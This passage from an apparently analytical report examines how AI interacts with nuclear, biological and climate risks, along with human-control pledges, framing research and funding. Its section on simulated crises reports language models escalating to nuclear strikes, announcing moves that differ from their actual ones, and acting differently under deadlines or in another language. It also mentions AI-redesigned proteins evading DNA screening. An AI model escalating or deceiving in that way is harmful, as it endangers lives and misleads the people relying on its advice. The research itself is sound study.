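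False information could add to the confusion. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, a doctored video appeared to show a Pakistani military spokesman admitting the loss of two aircraft. Leaders have better sources than social media, but a convincing fake could increase public pressure for revenge before anyone disproves it. SIPRI also warns that an adversary could tamper with a military AI system so that it misjudges a threat.

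Whether AI makes nuclear war more likely depends largely on which uses governments adopt first. Software that checks sensors or protects networks would probably reduce the danger, while software that speeds up attacks on forces entangled with nuclear ones would probably increase it. The American experience in Iran suggests that the use of AI to speed up attacks is well ahead of the safer uses.

### Language models in simulated crises

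Researchers have had to simulate nuclear crises to see how AI might behave in them. An early and influential study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), had copies of a language model govern eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, a country could choose among 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers ran each of five models ten times in each of three scenarios.

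All five models tended to build up their armed forces, and some runs escalated suddenly in ways that the researchers could not predict. Nuclear strikes were rare. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never ordered one. Strikes made up about 0.2 per cent of GPT-3.5's actions, and about 7 per cent for a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not trained to follow instructions or behave safely. These models are long obsolete, and the study is mainly of historical interest.

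Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, put three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, in charge of rival nuclear superpowers. They played 21 games with a total of 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced its own move and then chose its actual move, which could differ from the announced one. Both sides moved at once. To represent accidents, the simulation randomly made some moves more severe, and only the side that had made the move could see the change.

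At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear war happened three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because accidents escalated less extreme moves by GPT-5.2. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear threats and strikes.

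Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2. It used nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. It won none of the open-ended games and 75 per cent of those with a deadline. A developer who had tested it only in open-ended games would have thought it far more restrained than it was.

Payne acknowledges that the scenarios are artificial, and some of his results may come from the roles he assigned. For example, he told the models that one of the two leaders was unpredictable, so it is not very surprising that Gemini described unpredictability as a useful tool. The 95 per cent figure also includes moves that accidents made more severe. A game with a winner encourages players to win, while real leaders also have to consider the people who would die.

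Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested nine language models in a game where a nuclear launch guaranteed victory and the other side could not retaliate. The instructions did not mention civilians or morality. Each model played the game 30 times in each of several conditions, making one decision per game. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched 40 per cent of the time in English and never in Japanese. Five of the other models launched in nearly every condition, whatever the language.

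In an additional test, Touchent told Claude Sonnet to write out all its reasoning in English, and it launched 93 per cent of the time instead of 40. When Touchent kept the English prompt but told the model to reason in Japanese, it launched 37 per cent of the time.

The largest experiment, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), produced much calmer answers. The researchers came from CSIS and Scale AI, a company that has worked on military AI systems for the US government. They wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear crises, arms control and the spread of weapons, varied the countries and wording, and collected about 380,000 answers from eight models. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time, but threatened it in 8 to 22 per cent of answers.

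Those answers were unstable. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same crisis question five times, with the options in a different order, it gave the same answer every time in only 43 per cent of cases. In 24 per cent, it chose a nuclear option at some times and a non-nuclear option at others. Models chose nuclear threats or use 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and about 10 per cent when advising the United States. The gap may reflect real differences in how the two countries plan to use their weapons, so it isn't necessarily a bias.

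| Experiment | What the model did | How often it chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | Governed a country for 14 simulated days | 0 to about 0.2 per cent of actions; about 7 per cent without safety training |
| Payne | Led a superpower against a rival for up to 40 turns | Tactical use by at least one side in 95 per cent of games |
| Touchent | Made the last move against a country that could not retaliate | 0 to 100 per cent, depending on the model, language and situation |
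| Jensen and colleagues | Chose one of five options in a written scenario | Less than 2 per cent of answers |

### What a simulation can show

Experiments that tested the same model got very different results. GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93 per cent of Touchent's runs but chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers in the study by Jensen and colleagues. Gemini 3.1 Pro shows a similar gap. The rules, the wording and the available options account for most of the difference, so neither experiment measures how likely a model is to recommend a nuclear strike in general. For the same reason, it is a mistake to quote the 95 per cent from Payne's games as a forecast.

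Simulations can show that a behaviour is possible and that small changes can bring it out. This is a serious finding for anyone who wants to use a language model as an adviser. If a general asks the same question twice and gets a conventional attack the first time and a nuclear threat the second, the general learns mostly that the tool is unreliable. Asking only once would be more dangerous, because the general would not see the inconsistency.

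These experiments also left out features of a real command system, where officers compare several sources, lawyers review plans, and procedures exist to confirm that an order is genuine. Payne notes that nobody has proposed letting a language model decide on a launch. A model is more likely to summarise intelligence or draft options, and its influence would then depend on how the people reading its work behaved. The West Point experiment tested people, but not in a crisis, and the simulations had no human participants. Researchers have yet to properly study how people use a model in a crisis, and neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues gave the same scenarios to human experts for comparison.

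Developers have also replaced most of these models with much more capable ones. The newer models may be steadier, but confirming that would require testing the exact system an armed force intends to use, with its own instructions and data.

### American and Chinese promises of human control

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States had made a similar commitment in 2022. By June 2025 just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states had made one, according to SIPRI. By August 2026 Jensen and colleagues counted seven, all except North Korea and Israel, though they included any commitment made "in some form".

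President Trump has been less interested in international rules for AI than Xi. When Xi visited the White House in September 2026, he called for safeguards to keep the technology under human control while Trump resisted restrictions, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that they did agree to create a channel for discussing AI safety and to call the technology "super intelligence". Trump again rejected global regulation when he travelled to Shenzhen, China, in November, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

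After the Shenzhen meeting, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He listed this among the trip's major achievements, according to Lawder and Chiacu (2026) in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks, and that neither government has explained how it would work.

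The 2026 understanding covers all military decisions, not only nuclear ones, but it is weaker than the 2024 one. It calls for humans to be "involved", whereas Biden and Xi wanted them in control. An officer who approves a computer's list of 200 targets in ten minutes would meet the 2026 standard. Even the stronger 2024 promise leaves a gap, because a president could make the final decision alone after AI had selected all the information and written all the options.

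Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) conclude in a SIPRI report, *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, that states broadly agree on human control of nuclear decisions but not on what it means or how to put it into practice. Human control would also be hard to verify, since no government will let a rival inspect the software in its command system. Promises to maintain it are still worth having because they demand little of states, rule out a fully automatic launch, and give diplomats a reason to question more limited uses of automation.

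### AI and biological weapons

Researchers can study AI's effect on biological risk more directly, by testing whether AI helps people do laboratory work. Early results depended heavily on what researchers measured. In April 2025 SecureBio, an American nonprofit, and its partners published a test of practical virology knowledge. OpenAI's o3 model answered about 44 per cent of the questions correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22 per cent on questions in their own specialities.

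AI companies took such results seriously. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI took similar precautions with a new agent two months later. Neither company said it had proof that its system would give an attacker substantial help.

Laboratory work is harder than answering questions, because beginners spill things, contaminate samples and don't know what they have done wrong. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial to test whether AI helps beginners with this work. It gave 153 beginners eight weeks to complete a set of laboratory tasks. Half of the beginners could use AI, and the other half had only the internet. About 5 per cent of the AI group finished the main sequence of tasks, compared with about 7 per cent of the internet-only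 group.

Only four people in one group and five in the other had finished, too few to show a clear failure for AI. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant. Across the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. The AI of mid-2025 might therefore have slightly hindered beginners or more than doubled their success. Models have improved a lot since then, so the trial can't show what AI would do for beginners now.

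People with scientific training but a few gaps in their knowledge may be a greater worry than beginners. They could get much more from an AI adviser, because they would recognise good advice and have the skill to follow it. A large state programme would already have the experts it needed. The group in between is small, though, because few people with scientific training have ever wanted to cause a pandemic.

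In October 2025 Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that specialised AI design software could redesign known harmful proteins so that the screening programs used by DNA suppliers often failed to recognise them. They told the suppliers before publishing, and updated programs caught about 97 per cent of the designs most likely to work. The researchers didn't make the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been harmful.

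AI has probably raised biological risk already, though nobody can say by how much. The evidence is better than for nuclear war because researchers can watch people attempt a relevant task, but that task is only part of what an attack would require. The same AI systems also help scientists develop vaccines and detect outbreaks.

### Electricity, reactors and weather forecasts

AI affects climate change most directly by using electricity. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to Enlit World. In November 2026 the International Energy Agency projected that they would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, with AI facilities responsible for roughly three-quarters of the increase (Asianet Newsable, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*). The 2030 total would be about 3 per cent of the world's electricity.

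If gas-fired power stations supplied all of the extra electricity, they would emit about 200 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or around 0.5 per cent of the world's emissions from energy. This is a real problem for climate policy but a very weak security link. In the earlier rough calculation, warming added about 0.2 percentage points to the risk of nuclear war over a century. If data centres caused 0.5 per cent of that warming, they would add about a thousandth of a percentage point. Even if this estimate is wrong by a factor of ten, AI's role in command systems is a greater concern for nuclear war than its electricity use.

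Governments have given data centres a security label anyway. In May 2025, in an executive order on advanced reactors and national security, President Trump told the Energy Department to begin designating AI data centres at its sites as critical defence facilities. As securitisation theorists would recognise, such a label can help a project get round ordinary delays, but it doesn't show that electricity for AI is a military matter.

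Technology companies have revived interest in nuclear power, which could link AI to weapons in another way. Microsoft agreed in 2024 to buy power from a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania that had closed in 2019. Google and Amazon have backed companies that design small reactors. Restarting an old plant in the United States, which already has thousands of warheads, does not spread nuclear weapons.

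The new designs deserve more attention because several need uranium enriched further than ordinary reactor fuel, though still below the level that international rules treat as directly usable in weapons. Five American specialists argued in *Science* in 2024 that those rules underestimate the danger and that governments should review them before the fuel becomes common. If American companies export such reactors widely, more countries will handle the fuel and some may want to enrich their own. This resembles a scenario from BASIC's focus group.

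AI is only one reason for that demand. Saudi Arabia wants to host large data centres and enrich uranium, but its nuclear ambitions are much older than the AI boom, and its rivalry with Iran explains its interest in enrichment better than its need for computing does. Proliferation is a real security concern, and the usual remedies of inspections, fuel agreements and export controls apply whatever the reactors power.

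Weather forecasting is the most promising connection between AI and climate change. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running an AI model alongside its conventional one in February 2025. The AI model is more accurate on many measures and uses about a thousandth of the energy to make a forecast. That year the Indian government sent AI-based predictions of the monsoon's arrival to about 38 million farmers, in some cases weeks ahead, to help them decide when to plant.

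Most of this is ordinary farming and disaster policy, but it could affect security somewhat. Good forecasts might protect farmers' incomes from bad weather, as irrigation and guaranteed work do, although nobody has tested whether they reduce conflict. On the Indus, AI models that estimate river flows from rainfall and satellite data could replace some of the information Pakistan lost when India suspended the Indus Waters Treaty, and help it tell whether low flows come from a drought or a closed dam. The models would need to be accurate enough for Pakistani officials to trust their estimates during a crisis.

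## Does a joint agenda gain attention and money, or divide them?

Some arguments for studying several risks together concern winning support rather than causes. A military argument might persuade people who ignore environmental ones, and a broader subject might attract more donors. Critics reply that attention and money are limited, so each risk added to an agenda leaves less for the others. Penrose uses this competition to help make the case for BASIC's project, arguing that because existential threats are "all competing for our attention", people need to recognise how closely they are linked. The same competition could also be a reason to study the risks separately.

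### Security as a message about climate change

Researchers test such claims by giving randomly chosen groups different texts and comparing their answers. In an early experiment, an article describing climate change as a danger to national security angered readers more than articles describing it as a danger to the environment or to public health. In December 2010, researchers gave each member of a nationally representative sample of 1,127 Americans one of the three articles, and readers clicked on the sentences that made them hopeful or angry. The health article aroused the most hope and the least anger, according to the results published in *Climatic Change* in 2012.

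Among people who doubted or dismissed climate change, the two sentences that caused the most anger were both about security. One cited a Pentagon review that called global warming a "key issue", and the other described efforts to limit it as a "win-win". The researchers suggested that these readers, who leaned conservative, may have resented seeing a cause they valued used to promote one they rejected. That is plausible, but only about 50 readers of the security article were in the most dismissive group. The article also angered people who were already alarmed about climate change, so anger didn't always mean disagreement.

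Singh and Swanson (2017), in *How issue frames shape beliefs about the importance of climate change policy*, tested whether linking climate change to other issues changes how important people think climate policy is. They paid American adults to read a paragraph linking climate change to security, human rights or the environment, or to read nothing, and analyzed 1,053 usable responses. About half of the readers also saw an official source, which for the security paragraph was the Defense Department. People who read nothing rated the importance of climate policy at 7.1 out of 10 on average, and no paragraph raised that rating significantly. Republicans who saw a paragraph with its source gave ratings 1.5 to 2 points lower than Republicans who read nothing. The drop was largest for the environmental paragraph, which cited the National Academy of Sciences, rather than for the security paragraph.

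Singh and Swanson also asked people to rank climate policy against five other global issues, including terrorism and the spread of nuclear weapons. This comes closer than most experiments to testing whether raising one risk's priority lowers another's. On average, the security paragraph did not significantly change the ranking.

Later experiments varied the source of the message. Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland (2019), in *The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications*, recruited 1,850 people online and attributed a warning about climate change to military leaders, climate scientists, Republican leaders, Democratic leaders or nobody. Readers were more inclined to see climate change as a threat to national security when the warning was attributed to military leaders, even if it was only about the environment. This suggests that the officers' authority mattered more than their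 argument.

*A call to arms for climate change* (Motta, Ralston and Spindel, 2021) reports the most encouraging result for supporters of a joint agenda. In May 2019, 1,702 American adults read either an article on the history of baseball or one of four invented opinion pieces, which were attributed to a soldier or a climate scientist and focused on either the environment or security. The strongest conservatives had an estimated 38 per cent chance of accepting that people cause climate change if they read the soldier's piece on security, compared with 16 per cent if they read about baseball. Their chance of being very concerned about climate change was 31 per cent, compared with 19 per cent, although the evidence for that effect was weaker. Their support for climate policies did not change.

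If such conservatives made up 15 per cent of the public, a 22-point rise among them would add about three points to the national figure. That would be a useful gain from a short article, but the lack of effect on support for policies matters more to anyone who wants governments to act. The Center for Climate and Security's summary of the study called the military's view "influential with conservatives", which was true of their beliefs but not of the policies they supported. Motta and colleagues also warn that people may forget such a message within days, and that outside an experiment they would hear politicians play down the danger. The defence secretary has been one of those politicians since 2025.

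"Security" also covers several different arguments. *Climate Change as a National Security Issue* (Gainous and Merry, 2022) compared messages about global instability, local threats and dependence on foreign energy. Messages about energy dependence had the strongest effect, but they moved Republicans in the intended direction and Democrats in the opposite one. Messages about global instability, the theme closest to the argument about drought and nuclear war, were less persuasive.

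A European experiment, *How framing and crisis saliency can reshape political coalitions* (Lindahl et al., 2026), asked people in six countries to judge identical policies justified by either climate change or energy security. Average support did not differ significantly between the two justifications, but their effect varied strongly with which crisis a person considered most important. A campaigner who changes the justification could therefore win supporters in one group and lose as many in another. That may be worth doing if a policy needs votes from both parties, but it doesn't increase the total audience.

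### Worry and attention

One theory behind the fear of dilution is the "finite pool of worry", which the psychologists Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer introduced in 1991. Under this theory, when people worry more about one danger, they worry less about others. In a 2004 study cited by the Association for Psychological Science, Argentine farmers' concern about politics fell as their concern about the climate rose, and vice versa. Weber (2006), in *Experience-based and description-based perceptions of long-term risk*, therefore advised campaigners to be careful when raising concern about global warming, because concern about other risks might decline.

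The COVID-19 pandemic allowed a much bigger test, because it suddenly gave almost everyone something new to worry about. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) found that as attention to the pandemic rose, attention to climate change fell but worry about it did not. An earlier version, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention* (2020), reported the same pattern for terrorism. These findings weaken the theory, which Weber, one of the researchers, had relied on in earlier work.

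*Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (2021) compares the answers 1,858 UK residents gave in April 2019 and June 2020. It likewise finds little sign that concern about climate change fell, and the residents considered climate change a bigger threat than the virus. Other evidence from the pandemic is more mixed. In one survey experiment, people supported climate policies more when the survey was about climate change than when it was about coronavirus, which suggests some competition between the two issues. But people who wanted action on one threat were also more likely than others to want action on the other.

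People can stay worried about one risk for years while giving most of their attention to another. Someone may still worry about climate change while reading only about a virus. Officials also have limited time. A two-hour hearing on three risks leaves an average of 40 minutes for each, however worried the legislators are.

Limited attention isn't a decisive argument against a joint agenda, because separate campaigns on climate change, nuclear weapons and AI also compete for headlines. A joint campaign might get coverage that none of them could get alone, as the Doomsday Clock does every January.

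People who study AI have a similar argument. Some critics say that warnings about human extinction distract from harm that AI already does, such as spreading misinformation and treating people unfairly. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this claim with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines that described AI as a catastrophic danger, a cause of present harm or a benefit. The catastrophic headlines increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about present harm, which was already greater. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Gilardi said that public debate should not be limited to one kind of risk or the other.

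These samples were much larger than those in the climate experiments, so a large distraction effect would probably have shown up. But survey respondents can say they are very concerned about everything, while the journalists, legislators and donors the critics are also complaining about have to choose. The title of the LessWrong essay *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* suggests the opposite effect, that one worry about AI tends to strengthen another. The experiments don't support that either, because concern about present harm stayed high but the catastrophic headlines don't seem to have raised it.

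People may also accept an alarming message and still do nothing. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. They argue that warnings of extinction have failed to produce lasting public engagement, and that people respond more to nearby harms such as lost jobs, unstable relationships and poor mental health. Several of them work for organisations that campaign or advise campaigners, which gave them a practical reason to find out what works but may also have inclined them towards a particular answer. Parthemore and Nolan (2017) similarly recommended that experts explain climate and nuclear dangers to policymakers in terms of public health and infrastructure. If both papers are right, the best way to interest people in linked catastrophes may be to talk about smaller, more familiar problems.

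None of these studies directly tests an agenda that joins climate change, strategic weapons and AI, though such a test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give some people a message about one risk and others a message about all three, then ask everyone to divide a fixed budget, which would force them to make trade-offs. Each group would need about 1,600 people to give a good chance of detecting a difference between 50 and 55 per cent in the share who fund a particular risk. With one group for each risk, one for the joint message and one that read no message, the study would need about 8,000 people, fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited.

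### MacArthur leaves the nuclear field

Grants test the dilution argument more severely than surveys do, because foundations can spend each dollar only once. The MacArthur Foundation paid for the 2017 project on climate and nuclear risks, and one of its programme officers was a member of the Working Group. According to its *Nuclear Challenges*, the foundation spent $100 million on nuclear issues between 2015 and 2020, after spending $460 million over the previous three decades. It called this programme one of its few "big bets", and another was on climate change, so it must have looked like the ideal sponsor for work that linked the two.

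*The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) estimated that private donors gave about $47 million a year to nuclear work, with nearly a third of it, about $15 million, coming from the MacArthur Foundation. After a review in late 2020, MacArthur decided to stop funding this work. Its staff explained in *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity* that they "did not see a line of sight" to the programme's ambitious goals in the time available. The foundation made about $30 million in final grants and closed the programme in 2024.

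About $3.1 million of that, or 12 per cent of the money in the four main categories of final grants, went to five organisations for work on climate and nuclear issues together. These grants were meant to reduce the safety and security risks of expanding nuclear power as a climate solution. MacArthur did not set out to fund research on whether warming makes nuclear war more likely.

The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024), which drew on interviews with 68 people, provides the most direct evidence on whether a joint agenda attracts donors. It found that few foundations supported the combined climate and nuclear work, and that many environmental funders still opposed nuclear power. Supporters of nuclear energy and specialists in nuclear security also distrusted each other. This suggests that combining two fields can bring the disputes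 of both into the joint work. However, the evaluation covered one version of the agenda, and a donor who opposes nuclear power might still fund a study of drought and war.

### New money for AI

Some of the new money for weapons specialists came from funders interested in technology. In September 2024 the Future of Life Institute gave $1.5 million for the project that produced *Converging Risks*, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Receives $1.5 Million Grant on The Artificial Intelligence / Global Risk Nexus* (2024). Older nuclear funders have also taken an interest in technology. The Carnegie Corporation of New York gave $500,000 to the Arms Control Association and two partners to develop safety recommendations for AI in nuclear operations.

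Carnegie gave the Federation of American Scientists another $500,000 to study, with BASIC, how new technologies might track mobile missile launchers and submarines (*FAS Receives $500k Grant On Emerging Disruptive Technologies*, 2025). BASIC had earlier used money from the Ploughshares Fund to study climate change, AI and nuclear weapons together. A small institute can evidently move from a broad agenda to a narrower one between grants.

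These three grants total $2.5 million, far too little to replace $15 million a year. Longview Philanthropy expected to spend more, about $10 million a year on nuclear security, according to Toma. A leader of its nuclear programme has argued that a nuclear war could make other catastrophes more likely, for instance by pushing frightened governments to rely too heavily on AI. Longview therefore funds traditional nuclear work partly for reasons drawn from the study of global catastrophic risk. Toma encouraged donors who wanted to steer the field towards such risks to act while MacArthur's departure left it open to change.

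Toma's totals cover only nuclear work. Individual grants show that donors have become more interested in AI and security, but without a similar count for that field, it is unclear how fast funding has grown. The grants also don't show whether the joint agenda has increased total funding. The Future of Life Institute's $1.5 million was new money for nuclear and biological specialists, but the institute might otherwise have spent it on different AI projects.

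### Did funders cause the move towards AI?

The order of events suggests a simple explanation, that think tanks turned to AI because MacArthur stopped making nuclear grants and AI donors offered new funding. The Federation of American Scientists fits this explanation well. It was one of the last organisations to receive a nuclear grant from MacArthur, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone's Final Grantees*, and by September 2024 it had the much larger AI project. The Council on Strategic Risks fits too, since its climate centre ran the MacArthur project in 2017 and its Converging Risks Lab began working with the Future of Life Institute in 2025.

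But MacArthur made its decision almost two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the reason it gave was unrelated to AI. By one account, nobody at the foundation was advocating for nuclear work by mid-2020, and its new president and board preferred to spend on climate and social justice. On that account, MacArthur moved money from weapons towards climate change, whereas the think tanks moved away from climate change and towards AI.

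AI was also becoming more important for reasons that no foundation controlled, so a think tank without AI donors would still have had good reasons to take up the subject. Before the Future of Life Institute made its grant to the federation, Congress had created a commission on AI and national security and had included emerging technologies in its 2022 Act on catastrophic risks. The technology also improved enormously in the same years.

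Donors probably influence the questions researchers ask more than the answers. *Federation of American Scientists (FAS)*, the Future of Life Institute's record of the grant, lists the subjects as nuclear deterrence, bioengineering, lethal autonomy and cyber security, but not climate change. *Converging Risks* therefore omits climate change because of the terms of the grant, not because the participants weighed the evidence and decided to exclude it. The record doesn't show whether the institute or the federation drew up the list.

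The conclusions suited the funder. When the federation announced the grant, it quoted the institute's president, Max Tegmark, warning of "devastating misuse and accidents" as AI grew more powerful. At the launch in May 2026, the institute's chief executive, Anthony Aguirre, called AI a "force multiplier" across nuclear, biological, cyber and military systems (Federation of American Scientists, 2026). Funders tend to choose partners who already share their concerns, so this agreement doesn't prove that the institute bought a conclusion.

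To show that donors influenced these organisations, researchers would need to find out what the organisations would have studied if the same money had come without conditions. Rejected grant proposals would help, as would comparing institutes that have unrestricted income with those that depend on successive project grants. If both kinds turned to AI at about the same time, donors' preferences would explain little of the change. Researchers could start with MacArthur's final grants, because about half of the money in the main categories, $12.8 million, was flexible support for ten established nuclear organisations.

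## How each framing changes policy recommendations

A think tank's choice of risks affects what it asks governments to do. An organisation that thinks drought can lead to nuclear war will want climate experts present when officials discuss nuclear weapons. One that only wants the largest catastrophes listed together will ask for regular assessments and more research.

### Five sets of recommendations

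In October 2020, two weeks before a presidential election, the Council on Strategic Risks asked whoever won to adopt a dedicated White House strategy on biological, climate and nuclear threats. The Council wanted the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to combine their analysis with early warnings from diplomats and aid officials, according to the Center for Climate and Security. The proposals covered the president's first 100 days and first year (PreventionWeb, *Confronting systemic security risks*, 2020). Because a strategy needs neither a new law nor another country's consent, a president could realistically have adopted one, and the next president could have dropped it.

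Werrell and Femia had considered that danger a year earlier, in *The Responsibility to Prepare and Prevent*. One American administration had issued a presidential memorandum on climate change and national security, and the next quickly rescinded it. They proposed creating institutions at the United Nations that would survive such changes. A panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) would assess climate security risks. A separate centre, led by a senior security figure who reported to the secretary-general, would watch for trouble and advise the Security Council. A third body would coordinate climate negotiations with peace and security work. If a new panel proved unworkable, the IPCC could add a security assessment to its reports.

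Penrose (2024) has the longest list of recommendations because each of BASIC's four focus groups wrote its own. The group on AI wanted the Security Council to oversee international AI rules. The group on climate change and nuclear weapons asked for an international disaster response force, emergency stockpiles, binding emissions cuts beyond the Paris Agreement, and attention to climate risks in nuclear command and control. Another group wanted governments to open their nuclear archives and give a say to communities harmed by uranium mining and weapons tests. The last group focused on the dangers of expanding nuclear power. Many of these ideas are sensible, but the groups didn't rank them, so a government that can fund only a few has no guidance on which to choose.

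In a RAND report, Willis and colleagues recommended that the United States and other countries use comprehensive risk assessments, fund research, talk more with one another, make plans where the evidence is good enough, and adapt their planning where research can't remove the uncertainty. They also listed possible measures for each hazard, from vaccines to deflecting asteroids. Some are very speculative, such as containing a supervolcano's ash with tents in the stratosphere. One drawback of making plans depend on good evidence is that engineered pandemics and advanced AI, where Willis and colleagues found the evidence weakest, would mostly get more research, while small asteroids and natural pandemics would easily qualify for plans.

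The most detailed proposals come from the Federation of American Scientists in *Converging Risks* (2026), which recommends a foundation of government expertise and five "pillars". For the foundation, the federation wants a larger Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that tests AI systems, and a reserve of security-cleared experts whom agencies could call on in a crisis. The pillars are:

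- testing AI systems and watching for early signs of dangerous abilities
- controlling the technology itself, including advanced chips, access to models and the security of the files that contain them
- stricter rules for AI in dangerous settings, such as military decisions and biological design
- giving defenders new tools before attackers can get them
- preparing hospitals, power grids and armed forces for the failures that will happen anyway

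The federation suggests that officials define thresholds for especially powerful AI, such as the ability to work alone on long tasks, and adjust their policies as systems approach them rather than on a timetable. This suits a technology that nobody can forecast far ahead. But the federation leaves open which measurements should trigger action and who would check them. Without those answers, the government could end up with what the federation calls "dashboard theater", indicators that officials watch but never act on.

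| Proposal | Who should act | By what means | Over what period | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Werrell and Femia, 2019 | The UN, regional bodies and national governments | A panel, a warning centre and a coordinating body for climate security | No timetable, though some steps had already begun | AI risk and most of nuclear policy |
| Council on Strategic Risks, 2020 | The US president | One White House strategy for biological, climate and nuclear threats | The first 100 days and first year | AI |
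| Penrose, 2024 | Mainly states, with researchers and civil society | Foresight, AI rules, stockpiles, emissions cuts and nuclear safeguards | Mostly open-ended | Any ranking of the proposals |
| Willis and colleagues, 2024 | The United States and other countries | Assessments, research, and plans where evidence allows | Risks over 30 years, but no schedule for action | Any ranking of the hazards |
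| Federation of American Scientists, 2026 | US agencies and AI developers | Expertise, testing, access controls, rules for use and resilience | As AI approaches agreed thresholds | Climate change |

### Strategies or specific decisions

Specialists on a single risk can often make more specific recommendations. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Bold Global Security Policy for 2025 and Beyond*, for example, Matt Korda and Mackenzie Knight proposed that the United States accept slightly more risk with its land-based missiles so that it could delay buying the expensive new Sentinel missile. An official can accept or reject this proposal, and anyone can see a year later what happened.

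A joint strategy can rarely be so specific, because no official below the president is in charge of missiles, vaccines and emissions. Better coordination may lead to better decisions on all three, as supporters would say, but it is much harder to check whether departments have "integrated" their planning than whether they have delayed a missile.

Separate advice can also come from a single organisation. For the 2020 election, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Priorities for the Next President to Reduce Nuclear and Biological Threats* presented two papers, one on each danger. Officials in charge of nuclear weapons could read theirs and skip the advice on pandemics. The drawback is that nobody has to compare the two sets of proposals or decide which should get additional funding.

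Experts who work only on nuclear weapons don't necessarily agree on policy. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Reducing Nuclear Risks* begins with changes to American nuclear policy and posture that would make nuclear use less likely. The Atlantic Council's *Nuclear priorities for the Trump administration* (2026) starts from a forecast that the United States will soon have to deter both Russia and China, each with an arsenal as large as the American one. People who accept that forecast are likely to want more or different weapons. Adding climate change or AI to the discussion would not settle this older argument about whether deterrence or restraint makes the world safer.

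### Would a measure still be worthwhile without the link?

A proposal depends on a causal link if it wouldn't be worth its cost without that link. Emergency stockpiles clearly don't depend on one, because food, water and medicine help after a flood, an epidemic or a nuclear explosion, even if none of these makes another more likely. The Federation of American Scientists applies similar reasoning to backup systems and basic computer security, which it calls "no-regrets investments". It also wants better screening of DNA orders and monitoring of disease, which it says would be useful even if the worst fears about AI and biology proved wrong.

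Other proposals would lose their purpose if the risks were not linked. Werrell and Femia recommend a "just add climate" approach, in which officials would build climate change into the Security Council's existing work on subjects such as terrorism and nuclear proliferation. If warming had no effect on proliferation, adding it to that work would waste diplomats' time. Testing AI models for their ability to help with biological weapons likewise makes sense only if AI could give such help, though in this case researchers can investigate the link directly.

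Under the Council's proposed White House strategy, departments could share forecasters and emergency plans without agreeing on whether drought causes war. But to justify moving money from arms control to irrigation as a way to prevent nuclear war, the White House would need good evidence that drought makes such a war more likely.

Early warning could be a common response to all three risks, but its value depends on what officials do with the warnings. Werrell and Femia mention American government tools for predicting instability that had, by one measure, a success rate of 80 per cent. Suppose such a tool covers 150 countries, five of which will suffer a serious breakdown in the coming year. It flags four of the five, but also a fifth of the other 145, which makes 29 false alarms. Only four of its 33 warnings, or about 12 per cent, are right. Sending diplomats or food to 33 countries might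 still be worthwhile, but cutting off trade with all of them would not.

The same problem affects Werrell and Femia's main example, Syria. Analysts in the Obama administration had ranked it among the Middle Eastern countries least likely to have an uprising, although journalists and UN researchers had already reported a severe drought there. Werrell and Femia argue that an institution collecting such reports might have foreseen the crisis. It might have, but drought reports would also have raised false alarms about Iraq and Turkey and given no warning of the uprising in Tunisia. Food aid for Syrian farmers would have been a good response whether or not the drought led to war. There is therefore a strong case for collecting drought reports, mainly to relieve hunger.

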